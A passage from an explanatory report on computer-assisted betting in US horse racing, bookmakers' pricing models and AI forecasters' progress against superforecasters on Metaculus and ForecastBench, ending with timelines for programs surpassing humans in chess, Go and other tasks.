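No one publishes a complete count. The table gives the main estimates, which cover different groups of bettors.

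| Betting covered | Period | CAW share |
|---|---|---|
| All US thoroughbred racing | 2003 | 8% |
| California, Elite's customers only | 2007 | About 3% |
| California, Elite's customers only | 2021 | About 30% |
| All US thoroughbred racing | 2022 | 33% |
| Santa Anita | July 2024 to June 2025 | 22.9% |
| New York's main tracks | Before February 2026 | 20–22% |

The national figures come from Pat Cummings of the Thoroughbred Idea Foundation, a think tank critical of the rebates, and appear in Horse Racing Nation's *Horseplayers are warned that computers ‘are not going away’* (2023). More recent national estimates range from 20–30% in Thoroughbred Daily News' *State of the Industry* to 30–35% in its *Week in Review*. The growth since 2003 may be somewhat exaggerated. Daruty told BloodHorse that CAW players used to bet through many outlets that did not track them individually, so the early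 estimates could easily have missed some of their money.

The betting is also very concentrated. Roeder extrapolated from California data that two Elite accounts might place nearly 20% of all US bets, though that may be too high. Records that Thoroughbred Daily News obtained show that one of the two bet just over $650 million through Elite in 2023, between 5% and 6% of the national total, but it may also have bet through other platforms.

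Marshall Gramm and Nick McKinney, economists at Rhodes College, estimated the share from public data. *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing* compared two bets offered at New York's tracks, one on the winners of the first five races of the day and the other on the winners of the last five. The two bets have the same takeout and minimum stake, but the tracks bar CAW teams from the later one. Gramm and McKinney measured how much of each pool arrived in the last odds update before the race, over four winter seasons at Aqueduct.

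| Pool | CAW access | Late money, 2022 | Late money, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five races | Open | 8.4% | 28.8% |
| Last five races | Barred | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| Win | Barred near the start | 11.0% | 16.8% |
| Exacta (first two in order) | Open | 17.5% | 44.3% |
| Trifecta (first three in order) | Open | 20.9% | 47.6% |

The gap between the two five-race pools grew from about 6 percentage points to a peak of 23 in 2024, then fell to 19. Gramm and McKinney took this to suggest that CAW teams supply about 20% of the open pool. From the larger gaps in the other pools, they estimated that the teams now supply at least 30–35% of trifecta bets, up from about 10% three years earlier.

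The five-race comparison is the stronger evidence because the two bets are so similar. But some of the growth could come from teams placing the same bets later, and the method misses any CAW money that arrives early. Gramm also has first-hand experience of computer betting. In 2023 he told a racing conference that he and a partner bet as much as $25 million a year with computers and rebates, according to Horse Racing Nation.

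### Did the computers drive people away?

Between 2003 and 2022, annual CAW betting roughly doubled, from $1.9 billion to about $4 billion in 2022 dollars. All other betting on US thoroughbred races fell by 64%, from $22.5 billion to $8.1 billion. In 2004, a racing industry study had warned that bettors paying the highest effective takeout would bet less if others paid a lower one (Daily Racing Form, 2004).

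The higher cost of betting can directly explain only a small part of that decline. A person who starts with $100 and keeps betting whatever comes back will stake $500 in total, on average, if the takeout is 20%. At an effective 22.5%, the total is $444, or 11% less. CAW could explain most of the 64% fall only if many people cut back or quit because they were losing faster or no longer trusted the odds.

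Gramm said many regular players who bet significant amounts had told him they were betting a lot less. Elite's main evidence against a large effect is that the rate of return for customers of XpressBet, an ordinary betting site under the same majority owner, fell by only 1.6% in about ten years. But that average doesn't show how many customers quit, and those who had been losing fastest may have been the most likely to leave.

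Much of the decline in betting on US races came too early to have been caused by legal sports betting, a popular alternative explanation. Annual betting on races fell from above $15 billion in 2002 to 2004 to just under $11 billion by the end of 2017, according to material from the Race Track Industry Program at the University of Arizona. The Supreme Court opened the way for states to legalise sports betting in 2018. That year Singer and Vonwiller, consultants at McKinsey, predicted that it would take little from racing. Total betting on races was about $11 billion in both 2019 and 2025, according to Angst (2026), in *Dollars & Sense*, but inflation had reduced its value by about a fifth. Sports betting may have contributed to this recent decline.

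There are also fewer US races to bet on. Lambert, an economist at the University of Louisville, notes that the number has fallen by around half since 1989. In 2025 betting fell by 2.1% and the number of races by 4.7%, so the amount bet per race rose (Daily Racing Form, 2026). Falling betting is partly responsible for the drop in races, because betting funds much of the prize money that attracts owners.

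CAW can also bring in money that a track would not otherwise get. Horse Racing Nation's *Sam Houston* reports that average betting at a small Texas track rose from $122,490 to $212,807 after the track admitted Elite's customers. The teams probably drove away many serious bettors, but they seem to be one cause of a long decline rather than the main one. The Illinois Racing Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists both sports betting and CAW as possible causes without measuring the effect of either.

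Even the teams need weaker bettors in the pool, because otherwise they would mostly be betting against each other and paying the takeout. Bill Nader, who headed California's association of racehorse owners, told the journalist Daniel Ross that nearly everyone would put the sustainable limit on the teams' share at about 25% of the pool.

### New York slows the programs down

The New York Racing Association (NYRA), which runs the state's main thoroughbred tracks and owns a fifth of Elite, has gone furthest in restricting CAW. In 2021 it barred the teams from betting to win during the last two minutes before a race. In February 2026 it extended the restriction to its other pools, but only for the last minute before a race (McKenna, 2026, *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity*). Teams can keep betting after the cutoff, but no faster than six bets a second.

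The odds became much steadier after the new rule took effect on February 11. NYRA's measure of how far exacta odds move before a race, where zero means no change, fell from 5.95 in January to 2.59 under the rule, according to Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026). CAW's share of betting fell from 20–22% to 12–13%, mostly because two of the roughly 20 players left.

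At first, ordinary bettors did not replace the lost betting. Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules* (2026) reported that from February to late May, CAW betting was down 48.4% on the year before and other betting was down 2.6%, which implies a total fall of about 12%. Betting on US racing as a whole fell by 3.4%, only slightly more than ordinary betting in New York.

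The summer results were more encouraging. During the five-day Belmont Stakes festival in June, computer-assisted wagering (CAW) fell by 44.7%, from $40.0 million to $22.1 million. Total betting still rose by 1.1% because everyone else bet 12.7% more, according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *CAW Play Plummets at Belmont Festival, But Total Handle Still Rises* (2026).

Bettors wagered a record $905.4 million on Saratoga's longer summer season in 2026. Past the Wire's *CAW Handle Fell. Retail Handle Rose. Saratoga Set a Record* (2026) reports that total betting rose 3.5% from the comparable period of 2025, while computer-assisted wagering (CAW) fell about 29%. The 2026 season had 45 days of racing, one more than the comparable period, so betting per day rose by only about 1.2%.

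Past the Wire also questions the split between CAW and ordinary money. NYRA defines CAW by speed, and it is unclear whether bets from a known CAW player who slows down to six a second count as ordinary. If they do, part of the apparent return of ordinary bettors is just a change of label. The totals are safer evidence because relabeling can't affect them. They show that New York could restrict its largest customers without losing betting overall at its most popular meetings, though good weather or strong fields may have helped.

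A track can also earn more from less betting, because it keeps more of each dollar bet by ordinary bettors than by CAW bettors. Jerry Brown, who sells racing data to large bettors, told Thoroughbred Daily News that the industry earns about a third as much from a CAW dollar as from an ordinary bettor's. By that estimate, the $17.9 million of CAW money missing from the Belmont festival was worth about as much to the industry as $6 million from ordinary bettors, who bet $20 million more than the year before. Elite says its customers contribute more per dollar than people betting through casinos and most other outlets.

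California's experience suggests that such rules will not eliminate late changes in the odds. Santa Anita brought in a two-minute cutoff for win bets in autumn 2025, and almost all the CAW money left that pool. In 15% of races, the winner's price still dropped by at least 10% in the last 30 seconds, according to BloodHorse. Ordinary bettors also wait until the end to bet on their phones.

In New York, a rule slowed displacement, even though people had become no better at judging horses. Bettors elsewhere are trying to force similar changes through the courts. Seven of them have accused NYRA, the track owner Churchill Downs and others of racketeering by favouring CAW teams. In September 2026 the defendants asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the bettors could not show identifiable losses (Conneller, 2026, *Churchill Downs, NYRA Fight ‘Rigged’ Horse Betting Pools RICO Lawsuit*).

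### Bookmakers can turn winners away

A racetrack takes the same cut whoever wins, but a bookmaker offers fixed odds and pays winners out of its own money, so a mistake in the odds can be expensive. For most of bookmaking's history, specialists called odds compilers set the odds from their knowledge of a sport, then adjusted them as bets came in.

Models suit this work because one forecast can price many bets. Suppose a bookmaker expects one football team to score 1.5 goals and the other 1.1. If goals arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of a 0–0 draw is e^−(1.5 + 1.1), or about 7%. The same calculation gives the chance of every other score, and the bookmaker can add these chances to set odds for a win, a draw or any number of goals. With a third of the match left, the bookmaker expects about 0.87 more goals, and the chance of none is about 42%. Bookmakers that take bets during play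 must update hundreds of such prices within seconds, which no odds compiler could do by hand.

People in these trading rooms now mostly supervise. They check the models' inputs, suspend betting when a data feed fails or a key player is injured, price unusual events, and decide how much the bookmaker can afford to lose on one result. Bookmakers rarely publish how many people do this work, so it is hard to tell how many compilers lost their jobs and how many now supervise models.

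Bookmakers also protect themselves by limiting the stakes of customers who are likely to win. A customer with a 5% edge who bets $1,000 at a time costs the bookmaker $50 a bet on average. If the bookmaker cuts the maximum stake to $10, the cost falls to 50 cents. The bookmaker can spot these customers before losing much to them, because someone who regularly gets better odds than those available just before the event starts is probably skilled.

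Gramm and McKinney point out that a winning bettor at the racetrack can keep betting freely. A bookmaker, by contrast, can refuse winners' money, so its model doesn't need to beat the best bettors, and its profits are poor evidence that the model has overtaken them. Bookmakers limit skilled people and programs alike, which makes it hard for either to build a long public record against bookmakers' odds.

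## AI reaches the level of the best event forecasters, 2011 to 2026

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring forecasts in the 1980s, after noticing that respected analysts of the cold war flatly disagreed about how it was going. He collected political and economic predictions from a widening range of experts, waited to see which came true, and published the results in 2005. The experts did barely better than random guessing, according to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

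Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and gave each of them a Brier score. After each year the project named roughly the top 2% superforecasters and grouped them in teams. As a group they stayed far ahead the following year, whereas people who had reached the top by luck would have slipped back towards the average. The project won the tournament, and a company called Good Judgment now sells forecasts by superforecasters to governments and businesses.

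### How an AI system makes a forecast

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program, called a scaffold, that takes them through the work in steps. One question in a 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. A scaffold might first have a model split this question into smaller ones, such as whether the company had hired banks and how long such filings usually take. It then searches the web for answers and discards pages that are old or irrelevant.

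Next, several models, or several runs of the same model, each write out their reasoning and a probability. The forecasting website Metaculus runs simple bots of its own, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* includes their instructions. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no", and one that ends in "yes". Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

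The program then combines the drafts. If five drafts give 55%, 60%, 62%, 70% and 95%, the average is 68%, but the median is 62%, which limits the damage if the last draft misread a news story. Some systems have another model read all the reasoning and settle on a number. Many also correct the result for past over- or underconfidence:

new odds = *b* × (old odds)^*a*,

where past questions determine *a* and *b*. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 1, a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes 8 to 1, or 89%. Benter's second stage at the racetrack did much the same, with the crowd's odds as an extra input.

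*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, suggests which steps matter. In a live test of one system, removing web search made the Brier score 3.6 times as high. The correction for confidence lowered the Brier score of bots' yes-or-no forecasts by 0.016. Until 2025 the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold, and simple bots with the newest models finished in the top five. By autumn 2025 nearly everyone used a leading model, and the five best scaffolds gained 5 to 11 points a question over the same model without a scaffold, about as much as nine months of model progress. Prize winners typically called a model 28 times per question and other entrants 7 times. But bots that took months of full-time work did no better on average than hobbyists' bots.

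*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one such system at work. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It launched three research agents, cited 212 sources and answered 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

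### Top bots against professionals

Before 2026, several papers claimed that AI had matched human crowds or superforecasters, but they tested the AI on questions whose answers were already known. The answer may have been in a model's training data, or a search may have turned up an article written after the event. In one paper, by Phan and colleagues, a system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions against the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better), but only after a confidence correction that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. The result did not hold on a different set of questions.

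Metaculus runs a fairer test. Since the summer of 2024, it has asked the bots and ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, some of the same questions about future events, and it hides the Pros' answers from the bots. In recent rounds, the bot team has consisted of the ten bots that did best on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

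The score uses logarithms instead of the squares in the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question it works out to

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / Pros' probability of what happened).

If the bots give an event a 70% chance and the Pros give it 80%, the bots score −13 if it happens. They score +41 if it doesn't, because they gave that outcome 30% and the Pros gave it 20%. An average of zero is a tie, and a negative average means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts each average into the probability the bots would typically have given an outcome that the Pros put at 60%. The conversion is approximate because questions with numerical answers use a variant of the formula.

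| Round | Bot team's score | 95% margin of error | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 | 60% |

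The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for a year, then nearly closed the gap in the next round, half a year later. The questions differed from round to round, so the bots may have been improving all along.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by luck in 93.5% of such rounds. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could still have had a real lead of a few points. The improvement since spring could also easily be due to luck.

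In the spring round the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The average score is the better guide. When the true chance is 90%, a forecaster who says 95% will nine times out of ten beat one who says 90%, but will still lose on average, because the loss on the tenth question is larger than the gains on the other nine. A single error can also move the average a lot. If the bots had given 1% to something that happened and the Pros had given it 10%, the bots would have lost 230 points on that question. Over 99 questions that is 2.3 points each, nearly twice the gap in the spring. Some bot makers therefore stop their programs from giving probabilities close to 0 or 100%.

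The bots did worse in the individual rankings. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. In the summer, four Pros did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The best spring bot averaged 20.5 points against the field, compared with 22.6 for the average Pro. The two teams were much closer than their individual members, so pooling probably helped the bots more than the Pros. But pooling only worked with good bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros.

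### The first win in the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, where anyone can compete against the bots on about 50 or 60 questions. A bot built by Metaculus came 25th in the Cup that ended around June 2025. In the next Cup, a bot from the startup Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first bot to reach the top ten, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). A Preseen bot finished third in the spring of 2026, behind two people.

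In July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave bots a 15% chance of winning that summer's Cup and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030. On August 20 a bot called Laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In September *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Cup for the first time.

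This is the best candidate for a first win in event forecasting, but like Deep Blue's win in 1997, it is weak evidence of who was stronger. Most entrants are amateurs, and luck has a large effect over so few questions. Only two of the ten best people in the spring Cup were in the top ten midway through the summer one, and the bot Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. Developers also enter many bots, which raises the chance that one will have a lucky season. The Pros' results that summer make it hard to argue that programs were already routinely ahead.

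### ForecastBench and the projected dates

The other main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, has run since 2024. Every two weeks the institute asks AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices, records of armed conflict and Wikipedia. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given 30-day period than its 30-day average for the previous year. The other half, "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

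Superforecasters answered a set of these questions once, in July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute adjusts every score for question difficulty. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. GPT-4.5, the best model then on the leaderboard, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.131. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

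Other people expected it much later. The table includes a February 2026 survey on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench.

| Who or what | Made or published | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Silver, election forecaster | 2025 | In 10 to 15 years |
| Tyler Cowen, economist | 2025 | In 1 to 2 years |
| ForecastBench trend | October 2025 | November 2026 |
| Superforecasters, median | February 2026 | 2028 |
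| Experts, median | February 2026 | 2030 |
| General public, median | February 2026 | 2033 |
| Metaculus trend, models without elaborate scaffolds | May 2026 | June 2027 |

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* on July 16, 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, was slightly less accurate than the superforecasters overall, but if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear by chance 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the best entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, which is weaker support for parity. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which depend more on judgment about one-off events.

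So the simple trend line was only about four months late, and most of the people in the table were probably too cautious. But the survey question was about beating the superforecasters, and AI had not clearly done that by mid-September. Harford reports that at about that time the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI scored 68.8. On this scale, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. A forecaster who gave a probability of 68.9% to every outcome that happened would also score 68.9, so both the superforecasters and the AI were still far from perfect foresight.

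### Old answers and many entries

Good Judgment has been the most persistent critic of the parity claim. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its points deserve a reply. *Not So Fast*, which it published a week after the announcement, objects that systems that keep improving are being compared with forecasts people made in 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although experiments in the original tournament showed that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure. Developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can train their systems for them.

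The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. A commenter on its October 2025 post objected that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. According to Good Judgment, about eight superforecasters answered each question, so pooling did improve the human score somewhat, though less than it would for a real team. The best reply to the objection about the 2024 baseline comes from Metaculus, where Pros and bots answered the same questions in 2026 and also scored about the same.

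Developers can submit new systems to ForecastBench every two weeks, and a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that one of them will eventually beat the human score by chance. Something like this happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of the four had fallen below them.

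This is a good reason not to read much into the single best score. It weakens the broader finding less, because 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard by July. Many of those entries may have made similar forecasts, however. Metaculus largely avoids the problem by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and comparing it with the Pros on another.

### Who beats the market price?

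Each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and a model can score well just by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much seeing the market price improves the models' forecasts. The institute runs its own plain models twice on the same market questions, once with the price and once without. They typically scored 51.5 on the 50-to-100 scale without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made their forecasts worse.

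Dominus then compared 527 entries, including the superforecasters, with the market. On the questions whose outcomes were known by August 11, 2026, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market price. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The comparison slightly favored the market, because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which reflected ten more days of news than the price the forecasters had seen.

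The two entries that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, whose average squared errors were lower than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. Either result alone would be hard to attribute to luck (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), and both entries had already been singled out in the argument over parity before Dominus tested them. It is reasonable to think both had a small edge. But the superforecasters' figure comes from 57 questions, and with about 90 entries roughly level with the market, luck alone would put about two clearly ahead.

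The finding of parity still holds, because the superforecasters saw the market prices too. One of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." But parity is less impressive on the market questions, which make up half of the benchmark, because both sides may have been mostly repeating the market price. They also had little room to improve on it, since half of those questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

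In July 2026, the Financial Times made a similar comparison using the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. It would take a long record to confirm such an edge, because the Fed decides only eight times a year and being certain instead of 93% sure improves the Brier score on a correct forecast by only 0.005.

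### Stories of large profits

An AI forecaster that could beat market prices by a wide margin should make money for its owner, and some owners report profits. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another reported beating both the prediction markets and the stock market. Alexander believes them but gives no trading records, so these reports are anecdotal.

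The first story requires the money to double about every two weeks for seven months. That is possible in small markets that few skilled traders watch, especially for a program that can check hundreds of them a week. The founder said it could not happen again, because the easy money on Kalshi was gone and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. Even if the story is accurate, it doesn't show that the program forecasts better than the best people. If traders set prices carelessly, a program could make that much through speed and patience alone. Founders whose programs lost money are also less likely to talk about it at conferences.

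Controlled tests provide little better evidence. One system scored 0.1002 on 64 live markets in August 2025, close to the markets' accuracy, but its makers said 64 markets were too few to tell which was more accurate.

### Is there room to beat the best people?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that superhuman AI is near, predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. In the same passage, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error" because events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

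This is plausible because part of the average Brier score comes from luck in the events themselves, which no forecaster can remove. The superforecasters averaged 0.083 on the market questions. If their forecasts were typically ten percentage points away from the true chance, that error added only 0.01 to their score, and a forecaster who knew the true chances would still have scored 0.073. Chess has no such floor, so an engine could keep improving until it was far better than any person.

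The weakness of the argument is that nobody knows the true chances, which depend on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose people know that a certain kind of vote passes 70% of the time but can't tell one such vote from another. They say 70% every time and score 0.21 on average, and their error looks like pure chance. A system that reads every local newspaper might discover that half of these votes have a 90% chance of passing and the other half 50%. It would score 0.17, although the world is no less random.

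According to de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, its system gained this kind of advantage by reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and following Vatican newsletters for another. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks that people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take them too long, and that AI can do the analysis.

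To clearly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, an AI would have to beat a team of trained people who had time to discuss and update their forecasts, with both sides answering the same geopolitical questions at the same time. The lead would also have to be large and last for more than one round. A score of +10 against the Metaculus Pros, about the size of the Pros' own lead in 2024, would be strong evidence if the whole margin of error lay well above zero. If scores vary as much from question to question as they did in the spring, it would take nearly 300 questions, or about three rounds, to have a good chance of detecting a lead of only three points.

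No round has produced such a result. In the newest, from summer 2026, the Pros led by a quarter of a point. That lead has barely changed since spring, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but this is only weak evidence for their claim. Leading models have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus, or three to four points between the two rounds, which is less than the margin of error of about seven points on the change. The win in the Cup doesn't refute the claim, because the human entrants were not a team. Alexander wrote in July that he had found no decisive argument against the prediction and expected the results to settle it within two years.

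The prediction is impossible to refute if the "simple automated tools" include an AI forecaster, because people can then always match the AI by copying it. The claim is testable only if their tools are much simpler than an AI forecaster, but the Pros already use language models.

### How forecasters' work is changing

Top forecasters now use AI to find information and check their analysis. In an experiment with 991 people, those who used GPT-4 Turbo as an assistant forecast 24% to 28% more accurately. Good Judgment uses AI for tasks from drafting questions to writing reports, but keeps people involved in all its client work. It argues for combining superforecasters and AI.

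Good Judgment mainly argues that people forecast better than AI when data are sparse or conditions are changing quickly. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment says a system that relied on market prices would have moved with the market. This is a single case, chosen by the company that got it right, and it applies only to systems that rely on prices. Good Judgment also says that in its client work it has not found AI to be as good as its superforecasters, but it describes the sample as small.

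The Metaculus results give some reason to doubt that people still add much to short-term forecasts. Since Pros use language models, the summer round was partly a contest between people with AI and AI alone, and it ended about level. But we don't know how much the Pros relied on AI, and pooling their forecasts with the bots' could still beat either team. Benter's method would test whether the Pros add anything, by checking if a formula that already uses the bots' forecasts becomes more accurate when the Pros' are included.

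People may have a more lasting role in deciding what to ask. When Good Judgment had AI write forecasting questions on complex topics, the AI assumed there was data that nobody collects, left the criteria for the answer ambiguous, and missed the political context that made a question useful. Harford argues that decision makers learn from working through a forecast together and lose that if they only receive a number. Tetlock, Mellers and their colleague Hal Arkes have found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

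AI is also creating demand that human forecasters could never have met. A team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer one question. Anthony Vassalo, who helps run a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND, said people would need months to make a first forecast on all the questions it wants to follow. Much of the new work therefore does not displace superforecasters, and there are no good figures on how much of their paid work AI has replaced.

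Many of the questions that matter most to governments and businesses are also harder to score than tournament questions. A minister deciding on a policy, for example, wants to know what will happen if it goes ahead. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), experts at the Forecasting Research Institute say that AI was significantly worse at such conditional questions about a year ago and probably still trails top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test and is also using a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

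Both human and AI forecasters have been weak at predicting progress in AI itself. By November 2026, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. That summer, top human and AI forecasters had given this a 5% chance of happening by the end of the year.

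## What made some transitions fast and others slow

Programs took nearly half a century to outplay the best chess players, but only about five years to out-predict the Hong Kong betting public. The table gives the dates for each arena. A question mark means a date is disputed or rests on weak evidence, and a dash means there is no good evidence for a date.

| Arena | First serious attempt | First win | Routine lead | End of useful human help | Displacement | Years from attempt to lead |
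|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical prediction | 1928 | 1928? | By 1954? | By 1954? | Rare | Up to 26 |
| Chess | 1957 | 1997 | About 2005 | 2014–17; early 2020s in correspondence chess | Little | About 48 |
| Backgammon | By 1979 | 1979? | After 1995? | – | – | Over 16 |
| Choosing investments | Early 1980s | – | – | – | By index funds, gradually | – |
| Horse racing | 1985 | – | About 1990? | – | Partial, from about 2003? | About 5 |
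| Executing trades and quoting prices | 1990s | – | By 2009? | – | From about 2000 | 10 to 19 |
| Limit poker, two players | By 1997 | 2008? | 2008–15 | – | No good figures | 11 to 18 or more |
| No-limit poker, two players | By 1997 | 2016 or 2017 | 2017 | – | No good figures | 20 or more |
| Event forecasting | By 2024? | 2026? | Not yet | – | No good figures | – |

Some of these dates are less exact than they appear. The clinical dates are for typical clinicians, not the best ones. Racing and trading had no public matches, so the algorithms' lead is inferred from Benter's results in racing and from the programs' share of trading. For poker, 1997 is the date of an early research paper, and serious work may have started sooner.

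The gap between an algorithm's first win against human experts and a routine lead over them was over 16 years in backgammon, about eight in chess, at most seven in limit poker and at most a few weeks in no-limit poker. Much of this shortening reflects longer matches rather than faster progress. Deep Blue's winning chess match lasted only six games, which left open who was stronger. Libratus played 120,000 hands of no-limit poker, and a clear win over that many hands is already good evidence of a routine lead.

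Chess is the only one of these fields with a reliable date for when human help stopped being useful to the programs, 9 to 12 years after engines overtook humans at tournament speeds. Experts did not lose business at any consistent stage of the transition. Stock pickers lost it even though no program had clearly beaten them, while chess professionals kept theirs long after engines had won.

### Where the clock starts

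The research group AI Impacts has measured how long programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. The table gives its figures for five tasks.

| Task | First program | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Years from beginner to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1951 | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 1957? | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | 1968 | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
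| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998? | 2018? | About 21 |
| Image recognition | By 1998 | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The end dates do not all mean the same thing. In draughts, the program Chinook became champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat Tinsley, so 1994 is closer to the date when programs matched the best human players than to the date when they overtook them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) also shows how publicity can make such records misleading. When an earlier program beat Robert Nealey in 1962, IBM billed him as a former Connecticut champion, but he first won that title in 1966. The date when progress ended is clearer, because in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

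In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, in a deciding match of only three games. To work around the small number of games, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses a version DeepMind revealed in October, which won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would win more than half of its games against him. It is safe to assume the May version could do so, since a player with an 11% chance per game would win at least two games out of three only about 3% of the time.

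The StarCraft date has the weakest support. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa 5–0 at StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time. An equally strong opponent would win all five games about 3% of the time, so AlphaStar was probably better than MaNa. But MaNa seems to have finished only 13th in that year's professional circuit, and Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, claims only a "broadly high professional level" for AlphaStar.

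Programs took three years to cross the human range in image recognition, partly because that range was narrow. The task is to name what a photograph shows, with five guesses allowed. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), five untrained people had a median error of 19%, and the best trained person on record had an error of 5.1%. Programs beat the untrained median in 2012 and the trained person in 2015. The trained person had practised on a few hundred pictures, and nobody makes a career of this task. Someone with decades of practice might have stayed ahead of programs for longer.

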